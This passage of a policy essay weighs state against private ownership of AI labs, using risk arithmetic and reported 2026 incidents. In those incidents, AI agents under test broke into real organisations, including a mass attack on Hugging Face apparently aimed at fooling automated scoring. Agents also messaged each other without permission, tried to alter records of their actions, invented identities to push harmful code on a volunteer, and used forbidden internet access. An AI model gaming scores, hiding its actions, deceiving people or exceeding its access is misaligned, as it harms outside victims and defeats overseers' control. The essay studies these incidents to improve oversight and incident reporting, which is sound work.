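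A state owner can also refuse a cut because it suspects damage that it can't see, but a regulator may not be able to. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Officials at a state owner don't need a judge, but they act on their own estimate of the damage, which may be wrong. They will refuse every cut, including the harmless ones, if they think *d* is above 1, and approve every cut if they think it is zero.

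### How little a clean record proves

Officials might try to estimate the risk from experience. Suppose every laboratory has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of *n* laboratory-years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that gives such a record at least a 5 per cent chance solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

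| Clean laboratory-years | Highest yearly chance still consistent with the record | Time six laboratories would need |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 4 years |
| 100 | 3% | 17 years |
| 300 | 1% | 50 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 years |

If a laboratory has even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the average loss is $100 billion a year.

Disaster records are also of little use for comparing owners. If a private laboratory had a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster each year and a state laboratory had a 0.1 per cent chance, there would be a 74 per cent chance that both went a century without one. Their records would then be identical, even though the state laboratory was twice as safe.

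The rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but a year without a catastrophe with one model is weak evidence about the next model. A clean record also makes safety spending look wasteful. Suppose an official pays for tests that remove a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. Even without the tests, there would be a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so her successor may well cut them.

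### The near misses of 2026

When disasters are too rare to count, safety engineers count near misses. In several near misses in 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside the test.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | When the agents reached outside systems | When it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (attack on Hugging Face) | July | 20 July | 21 July |
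| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. OpenAI had given its agents a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it.

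For about a week, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The manager in the 1997 model, by contrast, knows what damage he is doing.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which are useful only if someone recognises them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

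Near misses are also hard to turn into a probability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's *Incident Report* found that the UK institute's agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with who ran them. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, while Anthropic had wrongly believed that its agents were offline.

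Even with a reliable rate of near misses, owners could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe without knowing how many near misses happen per catastrophe. Airlines can estimate that ratio because planes sometimes crash.

The count of near misses may also fall because more capable agents hide them better. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. In the worst case the UK institute found, an agent invented false identities to press a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. The institute wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

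### Would a state laboratory have disclosed them?

The UK institute, a government body, published its findings a week after discovering them. Google, a private company, took longer to disclose its incidents publicly. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had told the three affected businesses and federal authorities, but initially chose not to go public because no damage had occurred. It confirmed the incidents only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. By then it was one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

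This is some evidence that a state owner can be open, but the institute had less to lose than a state laboratory would, because it had no launch or lead to protect. Its job is to find dangers in other developers' models, and 17 of the 19 actions it catalogued came from an Anthropic model. A state laboratory building its own models for military advantage would be closer to the position of the American nuclear weapons plants, which withheld information from their neighbours for decades.

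Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government project copy the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have helped in June if the staff on call had thought the alert worth sending. But it would have warned the project's leaders, its auditors and the president, not the organisations that the agents were about to attack.

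Victims can sometimes report an incident even if the laboratory doesn't. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the agents had belonged to a secret government project, the FBI might have traced the attack to its own government, and officials could have classified the result. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and the public would never have heard about those incidents if Anthropic had said nothing.

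Few of these disclosures seem to have depended on the law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor, but Australia is now considering a legal duty to report AI incidents.

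In the United States, private developers may soon report incidents to the government much as a state laboratory would. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior War Department official in charge of designing the reporting process. If only the government receives the reports, officials will be able to compare developers, but outside researchers won't.

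### One project with nothing to compare it with

Several of the 2026 incidents came to light because one organisation's disclosure led others to look. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that went back to April. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had helped run the tests. Irregular, which had also tested Google's model, told Google about that model's break-ins at about the same time. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. METR (2026) also scanned its own tests, and by the end of August it had no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders.

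A single secret project would lose the help of other laboratories in finding flaws. Suppose that five laboratories have the same hidden flaw, and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing it in a given year. If they share all their findings, there is an 83 per cent chance that all of them will know about the flaw by the end of the year. If each withholds half of its findings from the others, any one laboratory still has a 63 per cent chance of learning about it. A single secret project would have a 30 per cent chance.

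Comparing models also shows which behaviour is unusual. The UK institute tested seven models, and two misbehaved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. Most of the 17 came from a single agent, so this is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is worse. But a project with only one family of models could not have made this comparison, and might have assumed its own model's behaviour was normal.

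METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the widest comparison so far, covers the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR published this warning in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

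Private owners also limit what outsiders can investigate. OpenAI let METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the alert in June. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A secret project could give people with security clearances all of this access, but the government would choose those people.

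A government could keep two laboratories and have each check the other's work. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons when it founded Livermore in 1952 as a second design laboratory alongside Los Alamos. Two state AI laboratories would cost more than one and might compete for funds. If they trained similar models and reported to the same officials, they could overlook the same danger.
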